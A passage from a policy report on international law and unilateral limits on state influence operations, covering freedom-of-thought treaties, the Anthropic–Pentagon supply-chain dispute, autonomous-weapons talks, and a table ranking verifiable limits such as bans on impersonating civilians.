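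Some lawyers want to broaden the definition of coercion to include deception on a scale that prevents a population from making an informed choice. The broader definition would cover the worst campaigns, but a government could also use it against foreign journalists whose reporting it considered false. Nobody has a good test for when an audience stops deciding for itself, and the chatbot experiments do not provide one, because accurate arguments changed people's minds too.

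A 2021 report by UN experts, including Russians, Chinese and Americans, suggests a more promising approach. It describes a "worrying increase" in states' use of covert information campaigns to influence other countries. The word "covert" is useful because a rule against hiding the sender would still allow openly attributed broadcasts. But the experts described these campaigns only as a threat and did not propose a norm against them.

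### Legal footholds

The broadest protection for minds is in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty with more than 170 member countries. Article 18 protects freedom of thought, which governments may never restrict, even in an emergency, although they may restrict speech for reasons such as public order. In 2021 Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's expert on freedom of religion or belief, proposed that freedom of thought includes a right not to reveal one's thoughts and a right not to have them impermissibly altered.

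This could support a rule against governments manipulating their own people. It protects foreigners much less, because the covenant covers people within a state's territory and jurisdiction, and the United States has long maintained that its obligations do not apply abroad. China has signed the covenant but never ratified it. Courts have also rarely had to decide what distinguishes improper alteration from advertising.

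Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to ban "any propaganda for war" by law. The UN committee that monitors the treaty interprets this as propaganda for aggression, so the ban does not cover calls for self-defense. The United States joined on the condition that it need not restrict free speech, and several European governments also opted out of the clause. But in 2022 the EU's General Court cited the clause when it upheld a ban on the Russian broadcaster RT France, which had supported the invasion of Ukraine. The clause might cover the part of an influence campaign that prepares a population for an invasion, but most campaigns do not call for war.

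The 1936 *International Convention concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace* is the closest thing to a treaty on influence. The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, sponsored it after governments began using radio to reach one another's citizens. The states that joined the convention promised to stop broadcasts from their territory that incited foreign listeners to revolt or war, and to prevent broadcasts that damaged international understanding with statements the people responsible knew, or should have known, to be false.

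The convention took effect in 1938, but Germany, Italy and Japan never joined, and the Second World War began the next year. In the 1980s the Soviet Union and several of its allies joined, while Australia, Britain, France and the Netherlands withdrew. A ban on false statements required someone to judge what was false, and Western governments evidently did not want to debate that with Moscow. The convention still exists, though governments rarely mention it.

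Law on neurotechnology (devices that record or alter brain activity) is newer and developing faster. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete a former senator's brain data. In November 2025, member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific organization, adopted a nonbinding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology.

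These rules are easier to write because they cover identifiable devices, but that also means they leave out nearly everything influence units do today. A chatbot that changes someone's mind doesn't act directly on the brain. Older treaties already cover some of the stranger proposals for cognitive warfare. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits armies from using drugs to incapacitate enemy soldiers.

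### When a supplier refuses

AI companies can restrict what customers do with their models, and a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how much power that gives them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which bases its account on the court's opinion, Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Hegseth directed officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused.

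On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later the department ordered officials to remove the company's products within 180 days. It acted under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases.

Eastman (2026) reports in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* that the Pentagon mainly argued it need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential military operations. Supporters can add that Congress and the courts decide what the military may lawfully do, and that a private company should not be able to overrule them during an operation.

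Anthropic argues that a disagreement over contract terms does not make a company a security threat. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it says the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The company also says Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

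On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the exclusion 2–1, finding that the department had "ample support" for its conclusion. A federal court in California had already found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Anthropic asked the full Washington court on October 13 to rehear its case, and its request was still pending on November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

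The Pentagon has a good argument for choosing another supplier, but a weaker one for designating Anthropic a risk. It can decline to buy a product without labeling the maker a risk, and the label also affects other contractors' work for the department. But even if Anthropic wins, the military could still buy from companies that accept its terms.

Neither of the disputed restrictions concerned foreign influence, although surveillance of Americans would be a natural part of a military effort to defend their minds. Suppliers can detect some misuse on their own systems, but they can see much less once a military runs a model on its own classified networks. Influence units could also avoid these suppliers by using freely available models.

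### How long a treaty takes

The talks on autonomous weapons give some idea of how long a treaty on influence might take. In 2013, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary bombs, agreed to discuss weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. They took 13 years to agree that experts should start drafting.

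Support for rules on autonomous weapons was broad. On October 29, 2026, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on them, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a draft treaty by the end of 2027. But the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) works by consensus among its 128 members. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia considered existing law sufficient.

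On November 21 members gave the experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a mandate for a binding treaty. If the experts finish on time, governments will have taken 15 years to reach a text.

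The convention has not produced a new law regulating weapons in 30 years, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which cites The Guardian. A 2003 agreement dealt with clearing unexploded munitions after a war. But in 1995 members quickly banned lasers designed to blind soldiers, before any army had used them widely. That ban was narrow, and few militaries thought they needed the weapon.

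A treaty on influence would be harder to negotiate than one on autonomous weapons. Governments have not agreed on a definition or a negotiating mandate, and most of them already run influence operations. A narrow ban on one technique has a better chance than a treaty on cognitive warfare as a whole.

### Options that do not need a treaty

A government can also adopt a limit on its own and invite others to follow. In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests, and more than 30 countries have since made the same promise, though Russia and China have not. Such a test scatters debris that other countries can track by radar, so a violation would be obvious. In a security dilemma, each side reacts to what it believes the other is preparing, so a promise is worth much more if outsiders can check it.

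No limit on influence operations is that easy to check. The table ranks four realistic options from easiest to hardest to check.

| Limit | Who could notice a breach | What could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| **No impersonation of civilians or news outlets** | Platforms, researchers and the targeted country | Convincing AI personas, private messaging apps |
| **A published ban on targeting one's own citizens** | Reporters, courts, lawmakers and platforms | A claim that the audience was foreign |
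| **Reports to the legislature** | Lawmakers and auditors | Omitting an operation or giving it another label |
| **No covert messages on health or elections** | The same people who detect impersonation | The hidden sender, and disputes over the subject |

A limit on impersonation comes first because outsiders have caught such operations without an insider's help, as Facebook did with the American military's accounts in 2020. The targeted country can also look for fake accounts, so this is the only option that a rival could partly verify. The rule would need an exception for deceiving enemy forces in wartime, which the law allows. Checking compliance would get harder as AI personas improve, and it depends on platforms continuing to look for them and share what they find.

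One advantage of banning a military from targeting its own citizens is that the victims live where courts can demand documents and reporters can investigate. The ban would work best as a short published rule that covers spillover as well as deliberate targeting, because soldiers can always say they meant to reach foreigners. The Dutch and South Korean cases became public within about two years, which is quick for secret work but too slow to protect an election. American law already contains part of this ban, though a foreign government has little way to check whether the Pentagon obeys it.

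Legislators would notice immediately if a required report failed to arrive, but they would struggle to detect the more serious breach, which is officials leaving an operation out of a report. Giving auditors access to contracts and lists of accounts would help, since contractors have to send invoices even for secret work. Reporting to a committee does little to reassure other countries, but it is probably the easiest option to adopt because the United States already does much of it.

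A rule protecting subjects such as health and elections ranks last because enforcing it would require tracing a message to a government and showing that the rule covered it. A false story about a candidate's illness could be classed under health or elections, and one about fuel prices a week before the vote might not be covered at all. Limiting the rule to covert messages would avoid some disputes, since health agencies could still speak openly to foreign audiences.

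This last option might nevertheless prevent the most harm. The vaccine campaign in the Philippines put lives at risk, and a clear ban would have given the diplomats who objected something stronger than their own judgment to cite. A government could therefore adopt the ban for the sake of its own officers, even if no rival could verify compliance, and combine it with the rule on impersonation. Investigators who caught a fake account could then tell from its posts whether it had also broken the ban.
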